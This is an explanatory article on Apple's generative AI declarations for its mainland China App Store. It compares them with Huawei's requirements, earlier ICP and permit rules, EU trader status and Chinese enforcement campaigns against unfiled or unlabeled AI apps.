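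The case for a full filing is much stronger if the developer has modified the model. Suppose the developer of a legal app trains a downloaded model further on thousands of contracts. The original owner tested the model before this training, which may have changed what it refuses to answer. The developer therefore needs its own model filing, which probably can't be ready by January 31. A reviewer might accept the original owner's filing number, but that number belongs to a model the app no longer uses.

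A free model can also be harder to document than a paid one, even if the developer hasn't changed it. Apple requires an authorization document that names the developer, which an open license doesn't do. The model's owner has little reason to write a separate document for someone who pays nothing.

American open-weight models still need a filing in the Chinese registry, even when a developer runs them without sending anything to the United States.

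### AI in a minor feature

Apple's form has no exception for small features. If a furniture shop's app has a help window where an AI model writes the replies, the shop must answer yes, even if only a few customers open that window.

A help window doesn't count as generative AI if its bot only chooses from answers the staff wrote in advance, because the bot doesn't generate any content. If employees use AI to draft replies and then edit and send them, the shop could argue that this is internal use, which the Interim Measures exempt. The argument is weaker if employees approve every draft without reading it, because customers are then in effect getting replies directly from the model.

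The paperwork can be difficult for a shop whose app has an AI help window. The shop probably rents its chatbot from a customer service company, which in turn pays to use another company's model. Apple wants a letter from the model's owner that names the shop, but the owner may never have heard of it. The customer service company can request the letter on the shop's behalf, but it may have hundreds of other clients who need one before the deadline.

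Unless the bot saves the shop a lot of money, it makes sense to replace it in mainland China with a menu of prepared answers and a way to reach an employee. The shop can then answer no on Apple's declaration. If it keeps the bot, it could lose its place on the mainland store and the furniture sales that go with it.

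## What did Apple and other app stores require before?

More than three years before it introduced the declarations, Apple removed AI apps from the mainland store because they lacked permits. Shen's *Apple removes over a hundred ChatGPT-like apps in China* used data from Qimai, a firm that tracks Chinese app stores, to report that over a hundred apps with ChatGPT-like services disappeared on August 1, 2023.

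One of the apps Apple removed, ChatGAi Plus, had ranked ninth among the mainland store's paid apps. Another, OpenCat, connected users to ChatGPT. But Apple also removed apps built on Chinese models, including apps by solo developers, according to *Apple Pulls 100+ Generative AI Apps from Chinese App Store* (2023). Even Spark disappeared from the store. The Chinese voice recognition company iFlytek had launched the chatbot a month earlier with its own model.

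Apple told developers that their apps included content that was illegal in China. In its notice to OpenCat, quoted in Gizmodo's *Apple Removes Dozens of AI Apps From Chinese App Store*, Apple wrote that ChatGPT "does not have requisite permits to operate in China" and that deep synthesis technology needed permits, including a license from MIIT, the industry ministry.

Apple did not specify which license it meant. It may have meant the license that MIIT issues for commercial telecommunications services. Apple also told developers to comply with the Deep Synthesis Provisions, but filings under those rules go to the CAC, not MIIT. The Chinese text of the notice, which Han Kun quoted, ended with advice to consult a professional. Developers knew that a permit was missing, but not what proof Apple would accept.

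It is also unclear how far Apple was following orders. TechNode (2023) reported that the notice described the removals as "pursuant to orders by the Chinese government", but the notice to OpenCat referred to Apple's own review of the app. Both could be true if officials demanded removals and left Apple to choose the apps.

Licensing doesn't explain Spark's removal very well. The app returned about 12 hours later, and iFlytek told investors that it had been updated. A company could hardly get a government license overnight. A source close to regulators told a Chinese news outlet that the apps were removed because they did not meet standards for collecting and using data. An update could fix that, although the same source expected the removed apps to be gone for a long time. Baidu's Ernie Bot stayed on the store, but only people with an invitation code could use it.

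The Interim Measures took effect two weeks after the removals, so no developer could have had a filing under them at the time. Apple can now ask for a filing number and check it against a public registry of more than 1,200 services. Developers also know in advance which documents to collect, whereas OpenCat's developer learned of the problem when Apple removed the app.

### The ICP filing

At the end of September 2023, Apple began to require an Internet Content Provider (ICP) filing for new apps on the mainland store. The filing is a registration with MIIT, originally for websites, in which operators give the government their business details. It involves no test of what an AI model produces, so an app can have an ICP number and still lack the clearance Apple now wants for its AI.

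MacRumors noted that a developer needs a company in China or a local publisher to get an ICP filing. A foreign developer whose app is properly registered may therefore already have the Chinese partner it needs for an AI registration. Qu reports in *Apple missing from China's list of 26 registered app stores* that the ICP filing can take up to 20 days. Li An, who runs a five-person studio, told Qu's newspaper that the wait kept developers from launching an app quickly and then improving it through frequent updates.

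The app stores of Tencent and Huawei had asked for ICP filings since at least 2017, so Apple was about six years behind. In the meantime, foreign companies could offer iPhone apps in mainland China without registering there. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that five Western social media apps that China blocks, including Instagram and YouTube, had more than 170 million downloads from Apple's Chinese store over a decade (MacRumors, *Apple 'Concerned' About China's New App Store Rules Banning Unregistered Foreign Apps*). People could download these apps freely but needed a VPN to use them.

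Apple's staff discussed their concerns with Chinese officials before the company adopted the requirement. One concern was whether people in China could still get foreign apps through Apple's stores for other countries. The officials replied that Apple must strictly implement the ban on unregistered foreign apps, which they said would help stop scams, pornography and banned information.

MIIT's 2023 rules applied to every app store, including Android stores. Samsung posted a notice about app filing in its mainland store on October 9, 2023, and on December 20 it posted a guide to filling in the details. MIIT gave app operators from September 2023 until March 2024 to register. From July 2024, Apple could no longer offer apps whose operators had not registered.

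Existing apps had about nine months between Apple's first ICP checks and the final cutoff. Apple has allowed 76 days for the AI declarations, although a model filing takes much longer than an ICP filing.

It is hard to tell how strictly Apple enforced the ICP requirement. Fortune (2024) linked the removal of WhatsApp and Threads in April 2024 to a wider cleanup of defunct and unregistered apps. But the CAC's stated reason was national security, which doesn't depend on whether an app has an ICP number.

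### Permits for games, books, news and religion

By 2024, Apple also collected permits for four kinds of content on the mainland store, but not for AI, according to its *App information*.

| Content | What the developer needs | Who issues it |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Approval number | National Press and Publication Administration |
| Books and magazines | Internet publishing permit | National Press and Publication Administration |
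| News | Internet News Information Permit | CAC |
| Religious content | Internet Religious Information Permit | National Religious Affairs Administration |

Apple's treatment of apps that use someone else's AI model has a precedent in these earlier requirements. A developer of a news or religious app could submit a letter from the permit holder, much as the recipe studio now submits a letter from the owner of its model. A game developer could add an agreement with the operator that matched the approval number.

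For a news app, Apple asked for one or more of these documents: the permit itself, an authorization letter, a business license, an ICP license or "similar supporting documentation". Its requirements for an AI authorization letter are much more exact.

The older permits also applied only to developers who offered that kind of content. Other developers did not have to tell Apple that their apps had none. Every developer on the mainland store has to answer the question about AI, which is probably the biggest procedural change for those whose apps don't use it.

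### What Huawei asks of AI apps

Huawei's app store, AppGallery, has a much longer list of required documents for mainland China. It covers dozens of types of business, including pawnbrokers, auction houses and ride-hailing companies. The table compares its entry for deep synthesis and generative AI services with Apple's new requirements.

| | Apple | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of filing | Number and registered name from an algorithm or model filing | Screenshot from the CAC's algorithm filing system |
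| Another company's technology | Authorization or usage agreement from the owner, plus the owner's filing details | The partner's algorithm filing and a cooperation agreement |
| Security Assessment | Report and screenshot if the app has a feature that requires one | Report and screenshot for AI services in general |
| Proof of labeling | Not requested | Screenshots of the labels, or a statement on labeling |
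| When the documents are due | With the declarations; for existing apps, verified by January 31, 2027 | Before the developer submits the app for release |

The two stores differ most on the Security Assessment. The recipe studio might be able to answer "no" on Apple's second declaration, because its original app shows each recipe only to the person who asked for it. Huawei makes no exception for AI services that don't distribute their output, so the studio would need an assessment from the start on AppGallery.

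Huawei also asks for an assessment from apps for chat, online communities, dating, internet calls, short videos and livestreaming, whether or not they use encryption. Its list is closer to the 2018 provisions than Apple's example of end-to-end encrypted messaging. A developer who offers an app with ordinary group chat on both stores may already have the documents because Huawei asks for them.

Huawei asks developers for the labeling materials that Article 7 of the Labeling Measures requires app stores to verify. If users can't export AI content from the app, screenshots of the visible labels are enough. If users can download pictures or other files, the developer must complete Huawei's statement on labeling.

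Huawei's AppGallery requires extra paperwork for companion chatbots and other "AI-based anthropomorphic interaction services", meaning AI that behaves like a person. These apps need whatever algorithm filing and assessment report the provincial CAC office demands. Apple's Chinese declarations have no equivalent requirement.

### Apps that use another company's model

Both stores let a small developer rely on a supplier's filing. Huawei asks for proof that the supplier's algorithm has a filing of the "generative synthesis" type. The developer's agreement with the supplier should include details such as the algorithm's name or registration number.

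Apple accepts model filings, but Huawei's entry doesn't mention them. If a supplier can give the studio only a model filing number, that might be enough for Apple but not for Huawei. Many suppliers probably have both numbers, given the Chinese practice of double filing, but a developer who plans to use both stores should ask for both.

Huawei and Apple also have different requirements for authorization letters. Huawei's general rules require the letter to name the authorized app, state the terms, period of validity and date, and carry the authorizing company's official seal. Apple requires the developer's name but not the app's, and it doesn't mention a seal or an expiry date for this document. A supplier could write one letter that meets both sets of requirements.

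### Timing and penalties

A developer has to upload the documents Huawei requires before requesting a release, and the review then generally takes three to five working days. Apple lets a developer release the app in other countries first and complete the Chinese declarations later. Huawei can also restrict an app by country. If an app doesn't meet a country's requirements, people there can't find it by searching the store.

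Huawei is clearer than Apple about the penalties for dishonesty. It may permanently remove all of a developer's apps and freeze their account if the developer hides prohibited content during review and switches it on after release. Huawei doesn't say whether an AI feature without a filing would count as prohibited content, but a developer who turned one on remotely would be taking a large risk.

Huawei does not give a start date for its AI requirements. The sample assessment report in its instructions has a file name dated November 5, 2024, which suggests Huawei was asking for such reports by about then, two years before Apple. Its requests for proof of labeling are probably newer, since regulators issued the Labeling Measures in March 2025. Huawei's release instructions for some products also include a step called "AI Function Declaration", so Apple's store is not the only one that asks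 directly about AI.

Practice at the other Android stores is harder to establish. Samsung's notices about app filing concern the MIIT registration, and the titles on its notice list don't mention AI. All stores have the same legal duty to check filings, which gives Samsung, Tencent and Xiaomi a reason to ask for proof, but they may differ in which documents they want or how carefully they check them.

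### Trader status in the European Union

Outside China, the closest parallel is Apple's requirement that developers in the EU declare whether they are traders under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. From October 16, 2024, developers had to give their trader status before they could submit updates to apps distributed in the EU. On February 17, 2025, Apple began removing apps from the EU App Store if their developers had not given it.

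The EU procedure looks much like the Chinese one. Everyone who distributes apps in the EU must answer, including hobbyists. Apple verifies the information, and apps already on sale are not exempt. An app that fails can stay on sale outside the EU.

The difference is that a developer can answer "yes" without a government office first approving its app or technology. A trader gives an address and contact details, which Apple shows to EU customers on the app's product page so that they know whom they are dealing with. The recipe studio could collect everything it needs in an afternoon and would then have to wait only for Apple.

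For the Chinese AI declaration, a developer depends on the model's owner and on the authorities, who must approve the technology before Apple begins its check. An honest developer with a harmless app can therefore miss the deadline because officials are still reviewing an application.

The EU schedule also included a warning that was hard to miss. A developer who tried to submit an update in November 2024 without a trader status learned of the requirement while the old version was still on sale, three months before the deadline. Apple has announced no such intermediate step for China.

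South Korea also requires a decision from the authorities before Apple can offer certain apps. Some games need a classification number from the Game Rating and Administration Committee to be offered to users aged 19 or older. But Apple shows the field for this number only to developers of games and entertainment apps with a 17+ rating. The Chinese AI requirement can apply to any kind of app, including one that passed every earlier check and then added a chatbot to its help page.

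## What do these checks achieve, and what do they cost?

Apple's declarations were less than three weeks old in early December 2026, and Apple had not published how many developers had answered yes or failed the check. Evidence on the effects of such checks therefore comes from earlier Chinese rules and other app stores.

### Enforcement since 2025

On November 25, 2025, less than three months after the Labeling Measures took effect, the CAC announced action against apps that had broken them. MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025) reports that the CAC summoned the operators, gave them deadlines to correct the problems, and had apps removed from stores or shut down. Digital Policy Alert also lists warnings among the penalties. The CAC did not say how many apps were involved, referring only to "a batch."

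Many of the faults were basic. Some services put no visible label on AI content, left the label out of exported files, or omitted the required metadata, according to *China TMT*, a newsletter from the law firm Bird & Bird. Some platforms where people post content did not check uploads for hidden labels, or gave users no way to declare that a post contained AI content.

Large companies made similar mistakes. In April 2026, the CAC named three ByteDance products for AI labeling failures: the video editor Jianying (CapCut abroad), the AI character creator Catbox, and the image and video generator Jimeng. Local regulators summoned the operators, issued warnings and penalized the staff responsible, according to *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026). ByteDance already had a filed model, so a filing number is weak evidence that a company's apps label their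 output.

The CAC also runs yearly campaigns against AI misuse. The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) covered the first phase of the 2025 campaign. The 2026 campaign was a four-month effort (Xinhua, *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production*, 2026). Its first phase targeted unfiled models, weak content filters, missing labels and the planting of bad training data (新华网, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作*, 2026). The second phase focused on false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar material and harm to minors (Xinhua, *China cracks down on AI misuse*, 2026). The CAC took smaller actions between the campaigns, including one on unlabeled posts that TechNode (2026) covered in February.

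| Announced | Target | Items removed | Accounts penalized | Apps and other products penalized | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | AI misuse, first phase | 960,000+ | 3,700+ | 3,500+ AI products | The Star |
| November 14, 2025 | AI imitations of public figures in marketing | 8,700+ | 11,000+ | Not given | Bird & Bird |
| November 25, 2025 | Apps with missing labels | Not given | Not given | "A batch" | MLex |
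| February 2026 | Unlabeled AI content | 543,000+ | 13,421 | Not given | TechNode |
| July 2026 | AI misuse, first phase | 6 million+ | 26,000+ | 14,000+ websites, apps, agents and other AI products | 新华网 |
| September 2026 | AI misuse, second phase | 5.61 million+ | 49,000+ | 2,400+ websites and apps | Xinhua |

These figures show how much regulators and platforms removed, but not how much they checked or missed. The CAC gave more detail about a 2026 privacy campaign, in which regulators reviewed more than 20,000 apps and software components, ordered fixes to more than 4,000 and took measures such as removal against more than 400, according to MLex's *China tightens app-data governance, targets ad profiling in nationwide campaign* (2026). About a fifth of the products reviewed therefore needed fixing. The CAC's announcements don't give enough information to calculate a similar rate for AI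 apps.

The totals may also depend heavily on a few places. According to MLex's *China's financial hub details AI cleanup under Beijing's enforcement drive* (2026), Shanghai alone reported more than 4.87 million items and 18,000 accounts between May 13 and June 26, 2026. If the national totals for the first phase include these, Shanghai accounts for about four-fifths of the items. Shanghai's figure covers material that platforms "remove or block", so it may include items that no user ever saw.

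OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives a much higher figure, but it is hard to interpret. The source is an AI-written summary that doesn't give the period covered, and its total doesn't match any of the CAC figures above.

### What happened to app stores

In its notices on the two phases of the 2026 campaign, the CAC doesn't report a penalty for any app store, but it praises some stores. In July, it said Huawei had added a dedicated check of generative AI filings and labels to its store. In September, it credited Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo with stricter entry rules and spot checks of apps already on sale (刘, 2026, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作*).

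The CAC did not name Apple in either notice. Apple announced its own declarations four months after the July notice, which makes it a little more plausible that regulators were pressing app stores. But the CAC may have preferred to use Chinese companies as examples.

Regulators also give stores direct orders. In Zhejiang, they told stores to remove a face-swapping app that lacked a security assessment, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026). Shanghai's regulator penalized three AI apps that had no filing. These cases closely match Apple's two declarations. A store that asked for the right documents could have caught all four apps before anyone downloaded them.

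### Do services label what they should?

Penalties show that some services failed to label their output, but not what share did. To find out, researchers would have to generate pictures, text and recordings with a sample of services and check each one for visible and hidden labels. They could then post this content on Douyin or Weibo and see whether the platform warned viewers. Public studies of this kind in China are hard to find, and the CAC's campaign notices give no compliance rates.

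*Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) identifies which posts Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube should label under EU law, then measures the labels that appear. Its method would suit a Chinese audit, but its results can't replace one because the platforms and legal duties differ.

Even good labels might change less than regulators hope. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a label format in line with Chinese, European and American rules or proposals. People judged labeled content to be less accurate, but the label had limited other effects. Doubting a post's accuracy is more useful when the post is a fake disaster photo than when it is a correct recipe written by a model.

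### Finding unfiled services

The best argument for checking at the store is that Apple already has a list of every app and knows which developer supplied it. Otherwise, a regulator looking for unfiled AI on iPhones would have to search app by app. Under the new system, each developer has to say whether their app has AI, so an app that declares AI without a valid filing is immediately obvious.

There may be many unfiled services for these checks to catch. The CAC penalized more than 14,000 AI products in the first phase of the 2026 campaign, while only 1,586 services had completed model filing or registration by the end of June. Many of the 14,000 had probably broken other rules, but if even a tenth lacked a required filing, that would be 1,400 services, almost as many as had completed filing or registration.

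The same figure also suggests that the stores' checks have been inadequate, since thousands of products were still breaking the rules more than three years after stores became responsible for checking filings in January 2023. But the CAC counted websites, apps and agents together, so it is impossible to tell how many of these products had ever been on a store.

Agents, the chatbot characters or assistants that people set up inside a larger service, are a particular problem for this kind of check. The CAC's September examples included several agents with sexual content in their cover images, profiles or conversations. Even if the host app's paperwork is in order, a user could add a new agent an hour after Apple verified the app.

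A store check also depends on developers answering honestly. Apple's experience with "nudify" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, shows how difficult it is to catch developers who don't. Apple and Google banned such content but still offered the apps, according to a Tech Transparency Project report covered in Bloomberg Government's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026). Anyone could find them by searching for words like "undress".

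Some developers hide a feature during review and switch it on afterward. Apple updated its guidelines against this practice in October 2026, according to AppleInsider's *Generative AI porn apps targeted in App Review Guidelines update* (2026). Under the new guideline 2.5.19, a developer who does this can lose the app and membership in Apple's developer program, according to IT之家 (IT Home)'s *苹果App Store新规落地，AI深度伪造迎来最严审核* (2026). Apple can therefore clearly penalize a developer who answers no in China and later unlocks a nudify tool. It is less clear that the guideline would cover a harmless chatbot that the developer forgot to declare.

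When Apple does know about a problem, it can use its control of the App Store to get a developer to change its product. Earlier in 2026, it threatened to remove xAI's chatbot Grok over sexualized deepfakes, and it approved an updated version only after xAI had added safeguards. That dispute did not involve Chinese filings, but it is better evidence that pressure from an app store can change an AI product than anything in the Chinese campaign totals.

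### Tracing responsibility and deterring fraud

Apple's form connects an app to its developer, a filed model and the model's owner. If the recipe studio's app gives dangerous advice, officials can quickly find out whose model produced it. This should help most with small, little-known apps, since regulators had no trouble finding the company behind the well-known Jianying.

These checks help much less with people who use AI to deceive others. Most of the examples in the CAC's September notice were social media accounts, including some that used face and voice swaps to imitate public figures for marketing. Knowing who made a face-swapping tool doesn't identify the person who posted the video. Social networks' own identity checks are more useful for finding that person.

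Fewer face-swapping apps on the store could still deter casual fraud, since people with little technical skill would have to look harder for a tool. Fraud is among the stated targets of the 2026 campaign. But the CAC's totals don't show whether fraud fell, and a rise in penalties could result from more fraud or more inspectors. A committed fraudster can run an open-weight model on a computer, where no store checks it and nobody has to add a label.

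### Routes around the store

The easiest way to avoid Apple's check is to offer the AI on a website. iPhone users can open it in a browser, and Apple never sees a filing number. The operator still has the same duties under the Interim Measures, and regulators can act against the site directly, as the campaign figures show. But a company willing to break the rules can still reach iPhone users this way if it loses access to the App Store.

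Mini-programs also avoid Apple's check, but a developer who moves from the App Store to WeChat still faces checks by Tencent, which has to police the mini-programs there, and by regulators, who look at them directly. MLex's *DJI, StepFun apps among 75 flagged by China over personal-data violations* (2026) reports that a technical unit of the CAC identified 75 apps with privacy violations in August 2026, and that mini-programs made up most of a group of 26 with inadequate disclosures.

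People in mainland China can also use an Apple Account set to another country, where the Chinese declarations don't apply. They would still need a VPN for many foreign AI services, and China banned VPN services from the mainland App Store in 2017, according to MacRumors. This route suits determined users and people who have lived abroad. I don't expect most iPhone owners to bother when Doubao and DeepSeek are easy to get.

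### The cost for small developers

Small developers such as Li An had already objected to waiting up to 20 days for an ICP filing. A missing authorization letter can delay an app for much longer, and the studio can't make a supplier reply.

The number of apps in China fell from 3.5 million in 2020 to 2.6 million in 2022, according to Qu, who linked the drop to Beijing's crackdown on large internet companies. Such rules are probably not to blame, since the drop came before the ICP requirement.

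Supporters of the checks can point out that more companies are completing registration. Bird & Bird gives 306 registrations as of November 1, 2025, and the total had reached 955 a year later, so registration is evidently possible for hundreds of companies. But the count leaves out developers who gave up or never tried, so it can't show how heavy the burden is.

Developers who also sell on Android stores have less to do, because Huawei already asks for similar documents. Apple has often been the last app store to close a loophole. Until 2020, it let developers publish games on the mainland store while they waited for a license, which Chinese Android stores did not allow. On August 1, 2020, it removed more than 30,000 apps, about 90% of them games, according to figures from the research firm Qimai in The Star's *Apple purges thousands of unlicensed games from China app store* (2020). About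 179,000 games remained, so Apple had removed roughly one in eight.

That is the clearest precedent for a large removal after a paperwork deadline. Staying in the store should be easier under the AI deadline, because the developer of a shopping or photo-editing app can turn off its AI features and answer no. Developers of paid games without a license had no similar option.

### The loss of foreign apps

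The mainland store was missing many foreign apps long before Apple asked about AI. AppleCensorship, a project that monitors Apple's stores, tested 108 of the world's most downloaded apps for a report with the free-expression group ARTICLE 19. It found that 66 were missing from the mainland store or unusable there, while only eight were missing from the American store.

In a much larger set of 40,049 apps, 27.5% were unavailable on the mainland store in March 2023, the highest rate among the 160 stores where the project had tested more than 3,000 apps. Censorship doesn't explain all of these absences, because some of the apps serve only one country and more than half of the rest were games, which need a license. These results predate the ICP requirement and the removal of ChatGPT-like apps in 2023, so they are a baseline for measuring later losses.

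Apple and Samsung got clearance in July 2026, but small foreign companies are more likely to turn off their AI for mainland users than to start a filing.

If many do that, users will mainly lose features rather than whole apps. AppleCensorship's method wouldn't detect that, because a writing app without its writing assistant would still appear in the store.

### The political tests

A filing number shows that a model has been through a process that includes political tests. Apple asks for this number, which makes those tests a condition of offering AI on the mainland store, even for an app that only suggests recipes.

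*Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how much these tests separate foreign models from Chinese ones. The researchers put 2,303 questions to 20 models across six areas, including 203 they wrote about constitutional matters, and several automated judges assessed the answers. The foreign models also complied at high rates, and the main differences between models seemed to be in areas closely related to ideology.

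This partly supports both sides. Foreign models can apparently meet much of what the rules require, so the tests are not simply a barrier against them. But the remaining gap is largely political, which suggests that a foreign company seeking clearance would mostly have to change how its model answers political questions. A model that does well on the benchmark could still fail the official test.

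Chinese officials describe the purpose differently. After the ByteDance case, a CAC official said that supervising labels would safeguard public interests and promote the healthy development of AI. Some enforcement fits that description, such as the action against sexual content that minors could see. But in the same campaign, regulators penalized accounts for using AI to rewrite the classic novels *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* and *Journey to the West* with absurd plots. The rules therefore help the authorities restrict literary humor as well as stop impersonation.

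### Apple's part in state control

AppleCensorship accuses Apple of over-complying with Chinese demands and of failing to explain the legal basis for removing apps. It wants Apple to disclose more about removed and rejected apps, improve its appeals process and challenge arbitrary requests. It also points to Apple's financial interest in Greater China, which brought in more than $74 billion in 2023, nearly a fifth of the company's sales.

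Apple puts the responsibility on developers, and in the 2026 notice about personal information it told the developer that "it is your responsibility to understand" local law and comply with it. If Apple refused to enforce Chinese rules, it could lose the mainland store, and users would then lose far more than unfiled AI apps. Developers are also better off with a list of documents and a deadline than with a sudden removal like the ones in 2023.

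Those are reasonable arguments for complying, but they don't resolve the complaint about secrecy. The takedown figures in Apple's transparency report might not count an app that fails Apple's own document check, even though the check is for a government clearance. They also wouldn't count a developer who switches off an AI feature or leaves the mainland store voluntarily.

Appeals may not help much either. Apple says it rejects most appeals against removals because most of the apps were illegal or fraudulent. An AI app without a required filing is breaking Chinese rules, so its developer would have few grounds for appeal unless Apple had misread the documents. Apple could answer part of the criticism by publishing how many apps fail each declaration, which it should be able to count from the statuses in App Store Connect.
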